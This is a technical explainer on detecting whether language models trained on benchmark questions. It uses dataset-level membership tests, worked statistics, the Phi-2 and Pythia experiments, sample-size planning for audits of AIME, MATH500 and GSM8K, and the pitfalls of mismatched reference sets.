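The collection's mean is 0.60 and its variance s² is 0.047. The reference set has a mean of 0.30 and a variance of 0.033. The t-score is therefore (0.60 − 0.30) / √(0.047 + 0.033) = 1.06. Multiplying by √4 gives an ordinary t statistic of 2.12, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.04.

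The collection's ranks add up to 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12, so the U-score is −12. Of the 70 ways to choose four ranks out of eight, four add up to 12 or less, which gives a p-value of 4/70, or 0.057. With a cut-off of 0.05, these eight questions would count as a detection under the t-test but not under the rank test.

Extreme values also affect the two statistics differently. If the first question scored 1.0 instead of 0.8, the collection would look more like training data, but the t statistic would fall from 2.12 to 2.05 because the standard deviation grows faster than the mean. The ranks would stay the same. This is one reason to prefer the rank test for small collections, where a single odd question can account for much of the standard deviation.

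Puerto's team ran both tests on collections of 500 documents from ten sources in the Pile. The rank test had the higher AUROC on eight of them, by 0.026 on average across all ten. The results varied so much between random seeds that no single difference is convincing, but the rank test did better overall. The researchers suggest that the scores do not follow the bell curve that the t-test assumes for small samples. Their own rule was to use the t-test for more than 30 items and the rank test for fewer.

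A different reference set can change the p-value a great deal. If the four reference questions had scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the t statistic for the same collection would be 1.00 and the p-value about 0.18. The AUROC would hardly change. Suppose a second, clean collection scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Its t statistic is 0.45 against the original reference set and −0.82 against the new one, and it ranks below the leaked collection both times. An unlucky reference set shifts the t statistics of all collections together, so it can make an audit fail without lowering the AUROC.

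### The experiment on Phi-2

The most important result for contamination audits comes from one fine-tuned model. In *Fine-Tuning with Divergent Chains of Thought Boosts Reasoning Through Self-Correction*, Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues (2024) trained several small models, including the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, to write more than one chain of thought before answering. The training data contained 8,008 questions from nine datasets covering school science, logic, grade-school maths, multi-step questions about facts and several simpler puzzles. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote up to four chains for each question, and the researchers kept only those that led to the correct answer. Chains averaged 124 tokens.

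Puerto and colleagues then tested whether their method could tell this model's training questions from other questions. They ran everything with five random seeds:

| Test | Material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 5,980 questions | 0.793 ± 0.024 |
| Collections of 20 | 100 collections from 10,000 unique questions, with 10 reference questions | 0.993 ± 0.012 |

An AUROC of 0.993 looks very promising for auditors, since 20 questions is a tiny benchmark. The team released a results file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and five of the runs in it match this set-up. The AUROC for collections was 0.971 in one of those runs and at least 0.998 in the other four. With 40 questions per collection, it was 1.00 in nearly every run. The numbers are also consistent with 100 leaked collections and 100 clean ones, rather than 100 in total.

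In the same file, the method could establish little about any one question. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it caught only about 3 percent of the members, whereas an AUROC of 0.79 would correspond to about 12 percent if the scores followed two bell curves of equal width. The highest scores were therefore weak evidence of membership, and the separation between members and non-members must have come from lower in the range, for instance from many non-members with distinctly low scores.

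The five seeds changed which questions went into the test, while the model stayed the same. The ± 0.012 therefore measures only how much the result varies with the choice of questions, not how much it would vary with another model or a second training run of the same model.

### What the model trained on and what the test scored

An auditor who hopes for similar results needs to know which text the researchers scored, how often the model had trained on it and whether the training loss covered it.

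The scored text was the question alone. The released scores for Phi-2 are in a folder named "questions", and the project page by Puerto and colleagues describes the task as detecting whether questions were in the training data. The ten scores in the first released record also fit a text of 32 tokens, far too short to include an average chain of thought. So the test used only text that an outsider would have.

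The number of passes was probably two. Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues trained each model for three passes, saved a copy after each, and kept the one that did best on a separate set of questions. For the Phi-2 version that writes several chains, this was the copy from the second pass. According to the instructions for the training code, UKPLab's *Fine-Tuning on Diverse Reasoning Chains Drives Within-Inference CoT Refinement in LLMs* (2024), the models on Hugging Face are these best copies.

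It is unknown whether the training loss included the question tokens. The training paper, the code's instructions and the model's own page, Hugging Face's *phi-2-dcot*, do not mention it. Some indirect evidence suggests that it did. The published settings include max_seq_length, which is also the name of a setting in TRL, a common library for fine-tuning. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, users had to switch on an advanced option to train on responses only. If the researchers used TRL and left this option off, the model trained on the questions as well as the answers. That would help explain why Phi-2's questions left a much clearer trace than those of the Qwen models trained on S1.

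### The same method on pre-trained models

Puerto and colleagues also tried their method on Pythia models, using collections of 500 documents from the Pile. In a second experiment, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia for four more passes on the Pile's validation data and used the test data as non-members. The table gives AUROCs for the three sources they reported in both experiments:

| Source | Pre-training, 2.8B | Pre-training, 6.9B | Continued training, 2.8B |
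|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from arXiv | 0.718 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Wikipedia | 0.665 | 0.844 | 0.997 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.479 | 0.497 | 0.885 |

Continued training made all three sources much easier to detect. In the two columns for the smaller model, which give the fair comparison, the value for Wikipedia rises from 0.665 to 0.997. Members and non-members came from a random split of the same source, so differences in topic or date cannot explain the improvement.

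Pooling worked here even though the scores for single passages were very weak. For single passages from Wikipedia, the AUROC after continued training was only 0.577. On pre-trained models, a passage AUROC of 0.51 gave a collection AUROC between 0.50 and 0.65, and a passage AUROC of 0.53 gave one between 0.6 and 0.9. Pooling was useless when the passage AUROC was below about 0.51, as with GitHub code before the continued training.

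Some runs also failed badly, which the averages don't show. On posts from the forum Hacker News, the larger model's AUROC was 0.709 with a standard deviation of 0.34 across the five seeds. With a spread that wide, at least one run must have scored below 0.5, meaning it tended to rank clean collections above leaked ones. Perhaps the linear map had so little signal to learn from that its weights pointed the wrong way.

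These experiments make the Phi-2 result look surprisingly strong. Pythia's extra training used almost the same settings as Phi-2's, including the same learning rate, on a model of almost the same size, and it lasted four passes rather than two or three. But the AUROC stayed at 0.498 on single Wikipedia sentences, which average 34 tokens, compared with 0.793 on Phi-2's questions, which were about as short.

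There are innocent explanations. The questions came at the start of their training examples, whereas the sentences came from inside longer documents and the test scored them without the text before them. Phi-2's training set was also small. But an unusually high score on short texts still needs a check that it reflects membership. In Puerto's own results for the larger Pythia model, single sentences had an AUROC of 0.865 for GitHub and 0.931 for a collection of web pages, although longer passages from the same sources gave about 0.5. The paper doesn't explain this, and it is hard to see how training could leave a strong trace in sentences and none in the passages around them.

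### Could the mix of datasets explain the result?

Phi-2's training questions and the other questions came from the same nine datasets, which sounds like a fair comparison. The proportions were very different, however. Puerto, Chubakov and colleagues took about 1,000 training questions from most of the datasets, but the test sets range from 100 questions to 7,405:

| Dataset | Share of training questions | Share of test questions |
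|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions about facts) | 12% | 46% |
| Coin Flip (tracking a coin through several flips) | 12% | 21% |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 12% | 8% |
| ARC (school science) | 13% | 7% |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 12% | 2% |
| The other four | 37% | 17% |

The membership paper does not describe how the researchers chose their non-members, or whether they balanced the datasets. If they drew members from the training questions and non-members from the test questions at random, without balancing, a classifier could reach an AUROC of 0.75 without using the model at all. It would only need to treat StrategyQA questions as likely members and HotpotQA questions as likely non-members. For collections of 20 questions, its AUROC would be above 0.99.

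That is a worst case, because the linear map receives only ten scores, not the names of the datasets, and could use only part of the difference. But the scores still carry information about the source. Coin-flip puzzles follow a template and are easy to predict, while questions about obscure people and places contain improbable names. A map trained on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members from an unbalanced mix would learn to use such differences. The low detection rate at 1 percent false positives is also what one would expect if much of the separation came from recognizing a few kinds of non-member, though it doesn't prove this.

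Two simple checks would isolate the effect of membership: computing the AUROC within each dataset, for example only on GSM8K questions, and running a blind baseline on the same 5,980 questions. The paper reports neither for Phi-2, so 0.793 and 0.993 are best read as upper estimates of that effect.

### Collections with both leaked and unseen questions

A developer may have trained on only part of a benchmark, so Puerto's team also tested mixed collections. According to the paper, the method still classified collections as members at a "contamination rate" of 20 percent, but at 50 percent it was right only half the time.

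The contamination rate appears to mean the share of questions in a collection that are of the wrong kind. At 20 percent, a "member" collection of 20 questions would have 16 leaked questions and four unseen ones, and a "non-member" collection would have four leaked and 16 unseen. The researchers describe the experiment as a test of robustness to noise, and the label on their graph refers to mixed labels. If the rate instead meant the share of leaked questions, the test would get worse as the leak grew, which would be absurd.

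On this reading, no method could have done better than chance at 50 percent, because both kinds of collection then consist of ten leaked and ten unseen questions. This result does not show that the test would miss a benchmark of which half has leaked. An auditor would compare that benchmark with a reference set in which nothing has leaked, and the experiment did not include this comparison. The result at 20 percent concerns collections with an exposed fraction of 0.8, so it does not show that the test can detect an exposed fraction of 0.2.

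Partial leaks are a known weakness of other pooled tests too. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025), whose test doesn't need the model's probabilities, excludes models trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts and argues that dataset inference is not the right tool for those cases.

### From the experiment to a real audit

The linear map is the biggest obstacle to repeating the Phi-2 experiment on someone else's model, because it requires known members of the training data. Puerto's team had that data and could supply 1,000 of them. An outsider who had such a list would hardly need the test, except to look for further leaks from the same developer.

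An auditor who has no questions known to be in the model's training data has three options. The first is to follow the original procedure of Maini and colleagues and learn the weights from half of the suspect benchmark. This halves the number of questions left for the test, needs a large reference set and brings back the problem of direction. The second is to choose a single score in advance, which needs no training data but may be the wrong score for this model. The third is to fine-tune a copy of the same base model on the auditor's own questions and learn the weights from that copy. This gives plenty of known members, but the weights may not carry over if the developer used a different learning rate, number of passes or loss mask. Puerto and colleagues tested none of these options on Phi-2, so the AUROC of 0.993 applies only to the version with known members.

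The reference set needs more care in an audit than it did in the experiment. Ten questions were enough for Phi-2. On the Pile, larger reference sets did not improve the AUROC, and the researchers concluded that an auditor does not need a large set of held-out texts. But the released results are consistent with a design in which every collection in a run used the same reference questions. In that design, an unlucky reference set shifts all the scores together and leaves their order almost unchanged, as in the worked example.

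An auditor has only one collection to test, and an unlucky reference set distorts the p-value for that collection. With 20 benchmark questions and 10 reference questions of equal variability, the reference set contributes two-thirds of the variance of the difference between the two averages. These sets are also too small for the t-test under the researchers' rule of 30. The rank test is safer at this size, and adding reference questions is the quickest way to make either test more precise.

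## How many questions are needed

The Phi-2 experiment reached an AUROC of 0.993 with collections of 20 questions. Auditing another model may take anywhere from three questions to three thousand, depending mainly on how well the membership score distinguishes individual training questions from unseen ones and how much of the benchmark leaked.

### The square-root rule

Suppose that the questions are independent and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, where the mean is 0 for non-members and e for members. Here e is the efficacy, the gap between the two means divided by the standard deviation among non-members.

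The difference between a random member's score and a random non-member's score then has a mean of e and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(e / √2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Averaging the scores of N questions leaves the gap at e but shrinks the standard deviation of each average to 1/√N. For collections of N questions, the AUROC is therefore Φ(e√N / √2). Applying the inverse function Φ⁻¹ to both formulas gives the pooling rule:

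Φ⁻¹(AUROC of collections) = √N × Φ⁻¹(AUROC of single questions)

For Phi-2, the single-question AUROC of 0.793 corresponds to an efficacy of about 1.16. Φ⁻¹(0.793) is 0.817, and multiplying this by √20 gives 3.65, so the rule predicts an AUROC of about 0.9999 for collections of 20. This assumes that every collection uses the same reference questions. Drawing ten new reference questions for each collection would raise the variance of each comparison from 1/20 to 1/20 + 1/10 and lower the predicted AUROC to about 0.98.

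Puerto and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.993 for collections, which lies between the two predictions. This is roughly what their single-question AUROC of 0.793 implies, so it adds little independent evidence that the method detects membership. If the mix of datasets inflated the single-question figure, pooling magnified that inflation too. With a true single-question AUROC of 0.60, collections of 20 would reach only 0.87.

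The next table applies the rule to weaker and stronger scores. Like the predictions above, its numbers are calculations from the rule, not measurements.

| AUROC for single questions | Efficacy | Questions needed for a collection AUROC of 0.9 | Questions needed for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | about 2,600 | about 8,600 |
| 0.53 | 0.11 | about 290 | about 960 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 104 | 343 |
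| 0.60 | 0.36 | 26 | 84 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 6 | 20 |
| 0.793 | 1.16 | 3 | 8 |

When a score is weak, a small improvement greatly reduces the number of questions needed. Raising its AUROC from 0.51 to 0.53 cuts that number by a factor of nine. Puerto and colleagues saw the same pattern on Pythia and described the relationship between passage AUROC and collection AUROC as roughly a square-root curve, steep at first and then flatter.

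But their measurements on pre-trained models were well below the rule's predictions. On Wikipedia, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a passage AUROC of 0.534. For collections of 500, the rule predicts 0.97, but the measured value was 0.665. On scientific papers, the 6.9-billion-parameter model had a passage AUROC of 0.557, for which the rule predicts 0.999, but the measured value was 0.943. Real scores are not exactly normally distributed, and texts from one source are not fully independent. The paper doesn't show which assumption failed, but the rule predicts too high an AUROC when the signal is weak.

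The rule also sets no minimum AUROC, so in theory a larger collection can always compensate for a weaker signal, but Puerto and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.51. A signal that weak is hard to distinguish from a slight mismatch between the benchmark and the reference set, and the effect of a mismatch also grows with √N.

### From ranking collections to testing one benchmark

A collection AUROC of 0.9 is not enough for a reliable audit. Under the same assumptions, and with a very large reference set, it corresponds to a power of only 57 percent at the customary 5 percent false-positive rate. A power of 80 percent requires a collection AUROC of about 0.96. Planning an audit directly in terms of power is simpler and also lets the auditor account for partial leaks.

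Shihab and colleagues model a partly leaked benchmark as a mixture. Let P₀ be the distribution of the model's outputs on unseen questions and P₁ the distribution on questions from its training data. If a fraction α of the benchmark leaked, the output on a randomly chosen question follows

Q_α = (1 − α)P₀ + αP₁

The average score then rises by α × e standard deviations rather than by e. With m questions, the standard deviation of the average is 1/√m, so the leak raises the average by α × e × √m times that.

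For a 5 percent false-positive rate, the auditor sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average for a clean benchmark. To exceed the threshold 80 percent of the time, a leaked benchmark's average must on average lie another 0.841 standard deviations higher. The total is 2.486, and setting α × e × √m equal to it gives the planning formula:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

Halving the exposed fraction therefore quadruples the number of questions. These are the calculated requirements for a score as good as the one on Phi-2 and for a much weaker one:

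| Exposed fraction α | Questions needed, AUROC 0.793 (e = 1.155) | Questions needed, AUROC 0.55 (e = 0.178) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 783 |
| 0.2 | 116 | about 4,900 |
| 0.1 | 463 | about 19,600 |

A score that detects a complete leak with five questions needs more than 450 to detect a leak of one question in ten. The Phi-2 result is for fully leaked collections, so it gives no reason to expect that 20 questions would reveal a small leak.

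### A limit that no score can beat

The planning formula covers only tests that average a score over the benchmark. Shihab and colleagues also derived a limit on any test that uses the same model outputs.

Their limit depends on a quantity ρ, which measures how differently a model behaves on members and non-members. For any output, let r be its probability on a member divided by its probability on a non-member. An output with r = 3 is three times as likely to come from a member. Among non-members, r averages 1, and ρ is its standard deviation:

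ρ² = average of (r − 1)² among non-members

If training leaves no trace in the outputs, r is always 1 and ρ is 0. For a test with a false-positive rate of τ, the limit is

power ≤ τ + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

When α × ρ × √m is well below 1, the second term is roughly half of that product, so no test can have a true-positive rate much higher than its false-positive rate. The detection boundary is therefore where α × ρ × √m is around 1.

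The efficacy of a score cannot exceed ρ. For two bell curves with the Phi-2 efficacy of 1.155, ρ is about 1.67. Shihab and colleagues prove a version of this limit for a fixed number of leaked questions. If one question leaked from a small benchmark of 30, their result implies that no test could have a power above about 0.2, averaged over which question leaked.

The gap between 1.155 and 1.67 also shows that a plain average loses information when the leak is small. In this idealized case, a test that gave extra weight to the most member-like scores could detect an exposed fraction of 0.1 with about 220 questions instead of 463. But designing that test would require knowing the two distributions, and the same weighting might not help on Phi-2, where the highest scores were weak evidence of membership.

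### AIME, MATH500 and GSM8K

Benchmarks for mathematical reasoning differ greatly in size. *PACE* (2026), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, evaluates its method on several of them. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, from an American secondary-school competition, have 30 problems each. MATH500 has 500. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for GSM8K* lists another 7,473 for training.

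Since an auditor can't make a benchmark larger, it is useful to turn the planning formula around and calculate the smallest exposed fraction that a test would detect 80 percent of the time:

smallest detectable α ≈ 2.486 / (e × √m)

With a very large reference set, the calculation gives these values:

| Benchmark | Questions | Smallest α, AUROC 0.793 | Leaked questions at that α | Smallest α, AUROC 0.55 |
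|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 0.39 | 12 | out of reach |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.10 | 48 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K test set | 1,319 | 0.06 | 78 | 0.39 |

With a score as good as the one on Phi-2, an audit could detect a leak of about twelve or more questions on AIME, or 6 percent of the questions on GSM8K. With an AUROC of 0.55, the smallest detectable α for AIME is 2.55, above the maximum possible value of 1. Even if the developer had trained on all 30 problems, the power would be about 25 percent, so a null result would be nearly worthless. An audit of GSM8K with the same AUROC could still detect a leak of about two-fifths of the test set.

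The larger benchmark makes smaller leaked fractions detectable but requires more leaked questions in total, because the clean questions add noise. An auditor who suspects one part of a benchmark, such as the questions that appeared on a particular website, should test that part separately. The auditor has to choose the part before seeing any scores, since picking the most suspicious-looking questions afterwards would produce false positives.

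Running the same question many times does not enlarge a benchmark either. *PACE* averages 16 runs on each of 30 AIME problems to get a stable accuracy figure, but for a membership test those runs give 30 observations, not 480. Shihab and colleagues count all outputs for one question as a single observation, and they group near-duplicates and paraphrases of a question in the same way. Repeated runs can still make each question's score less noisy, which may raise the efficacy.

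### A small reference set limits the whole audit

The calculations for AIME and GSM8K assumed that the auditor knows the average score of unseen questions almost exactly. In an audit, that average comes from a limited reference set and has its own random error. With m benchmark questions and n reference questions, the number to use in place of m is the effective sample size:

m_eff = 1 / (1/m + 1/n)

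For the 20 benchmark questions and 10 reference questions of the Phi-2 set-up, m_eff is only 6.7. It is always smaller than either set, so even an enormous benchmark can't make up for a reference set that is too small. For a score with an AUROC of 0.793, these are the calculated values of the smallest detectable α:

| Reference questions | AIME (30 questions) | GSM8K test set (1,319 questions) |
|---|---|---|
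| Very many | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

With 30 unseen reference questions, the GSM8K audit is no more sensitive than an AIME audit with an unlimited number of them. Adding reference questions helps a GSM8K audit a lot, but it soon stops helping an AIME audit much because AIME itself has so few questions.

An audit with n reference questions that requires an effective sample size of M needs M × n / (n − M) benchmark questions. If M is at least n, no number is enough. In one of their first experiments, Shihab and colleagues had 250 reference texts and planned for an exposed fraction of 0.2. Min-K% had an efficacy of 0.896, so it required an effective sample size of 192 and therefore 837 texts in the suspect set. The zlib ratio had an efficacy of 0.774 and required an effective sample size of 258, so no suspect set would have been large enough.

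Learning weights for several scores also uses up questions. The procedure by Maini and colleagues uses half of each set to fit the regression. That leaves 15 AIME problems for the test, which raises the smallest detectable α from 0.39 to 0.56 even with a very large reference set. The increase is greater if the reference half is also small. For a small benchmark, choosing one score in advance may therefore be better than learning a combination.

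Generating reference texts with a language model may not solve the shortage, because the generator also needs texts to train on. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports p-values below 0.05 on most of its datasets with fewer than 1,000 texts, counting both sets, and below 0.01 on all of them with 2,000. Those counts exclude the generator's training texts. When Zarzecki and colleagues had only 2,000 documents per source, the method gave the correct verdict in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 23 when the generator was trained on nearly all of each source. They could not run the method on the GSM8K test set because it was too small.

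### How well the planning formula works

The formula requires the auditor to estimate the efficacy before the audit, using a sample of known members and known non-members. Shihab and colleagues tested whether an estimate from one part of the data predicts the power of audits on another part.

After a smaller trial on a single model, their main test of this used six combinations of model and text source, with models of 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured the efficacy, then ran many mock audits with different values of α and m and recorded how often the audits detected the mixture at each setting (the observed power). The predictions matched the observed power closely, with R² between 0.83 and 0.98. R² compares the prediction errors with the overall variation in power, and 1 means perfect prediction. The average error was between 0.03 and 0.11 overall, but between 0.06 and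 0.25 in the middle range of observed power, which matters most for planning.

The members and non-members in this experiment came from different text collections, and a blind baseline separated them with an AUROC of about 0.95. The good predictions therefore show that the arithmetic works for two sets of texts with different scores, but not that the scores detected membership.

To make the comparison valid, the researchers randomly divided texts from one source into 700 members and 700 non-members, then continued training a model on the members. They did this for six small models, with 70 to 410 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles and on news. In nine of the twelve combinations, the blind baseline stayed close enough to chance for the comparison to be valid. They then used the planning formula to choose how many texts to use to detect an exposed fraction of 0.2 with 80 percent power.

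The formula gave too few texts in all nine valid combinations, and the actual power ranged from 0.01 to 0.74. In the eight combinations where the researchers could estimate how many texts were needed, the formula gave 54 to 86 percent of that number. The median was 59 percent, so an auditor would typically have needed about 1.7 times as many texts as the formula gave.

In three similar combinations from an earlier round, the power was only 0.56 to 0.67, even though the efficacy on the calibration data differed from the efficacy on the audit data by a factor of at most 1.35. The efficacy estimates were therefore not the main problem. The researchers suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down for the small samples the formula called for, which were 8 to 30 texts in that round, and that their permutation test was stricter than its nominal 5 percent. They did not test the two explanations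 separately.

Their solution is to simulate the planned audit:

1. Collect the scores of known members and non-members, and divide them into two halves.
2. Using the first half, repeatedly draw a mock benchmark in which a fraction α are members, along with a mock reference set of the planned size.
3. Run the exact test that the audit will use on each mock benchmark, and count the detections.
4. Find the smallest benchmark size for which the power reliably reaches 80 percent.
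5. Check that size on the second half, and increase it by 50 or 100 percent if the power is too low.

This table compares the two methods on five of the nine valid combinations:

| Model and texts | Formula's number | Power with that number | Estimated true need | Simulation's number | Power with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, Wikipedia | 72 | 0.74 | 84 | 120 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 410M, news | 26 | 0.62 | 44 | 52 | 0.79 |
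| GPT-Neo 125M, Wikipedia | 17 | 0.61 | 30 | 48 | 0.90 |
| OPT 125M, Wikipedia | 14 | 0.67 | 26 | 30 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 70M, Wikipedia | 22 | 0.01 | unknown | none | not applicable |

The simulation gave a recommended size for eight of the nine combinations, and the power for those eight was between 0.785 and 0.92. Six reached the target of 0.80, and the other two were too close to it to count as failures. For the ninth combination, no size worked in the simulation. The formula gave a size of 22 texts for it, but the audit detected almost nothing because the score chosen on the calibration data did not work on the rest of the data.

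The calculated requirement of five questions for a fully leaked benchmark is therefore only a rough minimum, because the permutation test may behave very differently from the formula with so few questions. Simulation would give a better number for a model like Phi-2, but it requires scores from known members. An outsider could approximate these scores using a fine-tuned copy of the base model, or calculate the smallest detectable α for several plausible efficacies and publish all of these α values with the result.

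Even with known members, a small calibration sample can be misleading. In an initial trial on a single model, with 250 members and 250 non-members in each half, the efficacy of the mean loss was 1.50 in one half and 0.86 in the other. These values imply effective sample sizes of 69 and 209, respectively. Estimates were much more stable with 800 members and 800 non-members in each half.

The models in these experiments were also small and old, and their additional training was continued pre-training on ordinary text. Shihab and colleagues tested no model fine-tuned on chains of thought, so it is unknown whether their power predictions hold for such models.

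Efficacy varied greatly with the type of text, even within their experiments. After the same additional training, GPT-Neo had an efficacy of 3.50 on Wikipedia articles but only 0.59 on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. For an exposed fraction of 0.2, an efficacy of 0.59 requires an effective sample size of about 440, which could not be reached with 250 reference questions. An auditor should therefore estimate efficacy on questions like those in the benchmark, not on longer texts.

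### Rewritten questions need larger samples

A developer's training data may contain a paraphrase of a benchmark question instead of the original. To measure how much this weakens the signal, Shihab and colleagues mixed SQuAD questions into the training data of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with four copies of each. They accepted a paraphrase only if its answer was unchanged and two other models both judged that it kept the original meaning.

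The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For each one, they also trained a clean model on the same background text without the SQuAD questions. They measured the gap in mean loss between exposed and held-out questions, then subtracted the gap in the clean model, which removes any difference that existed anyway. The results are in standard deviations, like the efficacy:

| What the model trained on | Increase in the gap |
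|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question with the same answer | 0.70 |
| Question and answer with shuffled word order | 0.44 |
| Answer or explanation only | −0.01 |

The order was the same for all five seeds. If the gaps are treated as efficacies, the planning formula gives about twice as many questions for paraphrases as for exact copies, and about five times as many for shuffled text. For an exposed fraction of 0.2, that is roughly 150 questions for exact copies, 315 for paraphrases and 800 for shuffled text.

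Training on answers alone left no detectable trace. This condition at first seemed to show an efficacy of 0.19, but the clean model had the same gap. An auditor without a clean model could easily have mistaken this gap for contamination.

The comparison between paraphrases and exact copies is not entirely fair, because only 138 of the 200 questions had an acceptable paraphrase and the paraphrase model was therefore trained on fewer leaked questions. The differences between neighbouring conditions also just miss statistical significance after correction for three comparisons. Rewording still plausibly weakens the trace, since the scores measure how probable the exact tokens are.

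### Missed leaks in real fine-tuning data

Zarzecki and colleagues ran 335 tests on 25 models with three dataset-level methods, and only 201 gave the correct result. Some failures were false positives from poorly matched reference sets. Others were missed leaks, including several in PLLuM, a family of Polish language models whose developers could supply the fine-tuning data. The procedure by Maini and colleagues often failed to detect training on two supervised fine-tuning datasets, even with about 1,600 examples from one and 1,150 from the other.

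Zarzecki and colleagues attribute these failures largely to the small size of the sets. But by the planning formula, 1,150 examples should be plenty if SFT leaves a trace like the one on Phi-2. If half of them were used to learn the weights, 575 would remain on each side for the final test. At the researchers' cut-off of 0.1, even a score with an AUROC of 0.55 should then have about 96 percent power. The repeated failures suggest that the score's real AUROC on this data was even lower, perhaps because the researchers used only a few simple scores.

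An auditor should therefore not assume an efficacy of 1.16 just because the model went through SFT. If the true single-question AUROC is 0.52 and the reference set is very large, the formula gives about 1,200 questions to detect a leak of all of them, and about 31,000 to detect a leak of one-fifth of them.

### Estimating how much leaked

Detecting a leak takes far fewer questions than proving how large it is. To prove the size of a leak, Shihab and colleagues designed a certificate that gives a lower bound on α, correct at least 95 percent of the time. It works with any score between 0 and 1 that the auditor fixes in advance, and it makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

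The certificate starts by dividing the gap between the benchmark's and the non-members' average scores by the gap between the members' and the non-members' average scores. If the result is a quarter, about a quarter of the benchmark probably leaked. To allow for chance, the method subtracts a safety margin from the first gap and adds one to the second. The margin for each average of n scores is √(ln(120) / (2n)), which is 0.068 for 512 benchmark questions and 0.098 for 250 reference questions.

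In the experiments, the averages of members and non-members differed by only 0.11 to 0.26. An exposed fraction of 0.2 would therefore raise the benchmark's average by at most 0.052, less than a third of the combined margin of 0.166. The lower bound was zero in every audit at this size. According to Shihab and colleagues, certifying an exposed fraction between 0.1 and 0.2 would take roughly 3,500 to 79,000 questions in each group, and even the lower figure is more than twice the size of the GSM8K test set.

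Even if all 512 questions in a benchmark had leaked, the certificate would typically give a lower bound of only about 0.21, assuming the largest observed gap of 0.26 and 250 known members.

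## Choosing the questions and the comparison set

A larger sample reduces only random error. The p-value is still valid only if the reference questions are unseen and come from the same distribution as the benchmark. Sharing a distribution means that difficulty, topic, length, style and formatting vary in the same way in both sets, so only training can produce a systematic gap between them.

The audit can miss a leak if the model also trained on some of the reference questions, because the test measures only the difference in exposure between the two sets. If a developer trained on half of each set, the expected gap would be zero. A mismatch in difficulty can also hide a leak, since easier reference questions can offset its effect.

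### More questions make a bad reference set worse

Suppose the reference questions are slightly harder than the benchmark, so that their average score is 0.1 standard deviations less member-like. This is a small difference: a score that separated members from non-members by the same amount would have an AUROC of only 0.53. With n questions on each side, the standard error of the gap is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the mismatch is 0.1 / √(2/n) standard errors. For a model that never trained on the benchmark, the calculation gives these results:

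| Questions on each side | Mismatch in standard errors | Typical p-value | Chance of a false positive at a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 0.013 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 7.07 | about 10⁻¹² | nearly 100% |

Larger sets reduce the random error but not the mismatch between them. A tiny p-value from a huge sample therefore shows that the two sets differ, but not whether training is the reason.

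A mismatch causes the largest errors when the score is weak. A mismatch of 0.1 looks like a leak of 9 percent of the benchmark if the score is as good as the one on Phi-2, but like a leak of 56 percent if the score has an AUROC of 0.55.

A small reference set that matches the benchmark is therefore better than a large one that doesn't. For a benchmark of 500 questions, 200 perfectly matched reference questions give a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and a Phi-2-like score would detect a leak of 18 percent or more with 80 percent power. With 5,000 reference questions and a mismatch of 0.1, the test would flag a clean benchmark 69 percent of the time, even though it appears more sensitive.

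### Random halves, official splits and new questions

Researchers who train a model themselves can get a fair reference set by randomly splitting one pool of questions and training on only one part. An outsider can't do this afterwards with a published benchmark, because if the developer trained on the whole file, the test would compare two sets of training questions.

A benchmark's official training split cannot be the reference for auditing its test split if developers may legitimately train on the training split, as they may with GSM8K. A developer who trained on both splits would leave no gap between them. The test split can serve as the reference for an audit of the training split, provided that the two match.

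A model can't have trained on questions written after its release, but new questions are less likely to match the evaluation questions. An auditor testing whether a model trained on AIME 2024 might use AIME 2025 as the reference, but one year's problems may be harder than the other's.

Two sets of texts dated only a month apart can differ noticeably. Das and colleagues compared arXiv papers posted in February and March 2023, a pairing that other researchers had chosen to avoid differences in date. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a marker for submissions to a computer vision conference. GPT-4's release and the conference deadline were both in March.

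Matching the sets on one visible property may not help much either. In a collection of Project Gutenberg books studied by Meeus and colleagues, members and non-members had similar original publication dates. A word-count classifier still separated them with an AUROC of 0.997, because Gutenberg had changed the standard text it adds to its files. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of every book, the AUROC was still 0.889, partly because of old-fashioned spellings. A maths benchmark could differ from new questions in equally trivial ways, such as the formatting of fractions.

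### Duplicates and multiple chains of thought

Several rows of a dataset may hold chains of thought for the same question and, like repeated runs, they are not independent observations. If an auditor scores k chains per question and the scores for one question have a correlation of r, then N rows are worth only

N / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent rows. With 500 rows, four chains per question and a correlation of 0.8, this is 147. A gap with a correct p-value of 0.16 would then appear to have one of about 0.03. The simplest solution is to average the scores for each question, and likewise for each group of near-duplicates. The auditor should also keep such a group together when dividing questions between fitting the weights and running the test.

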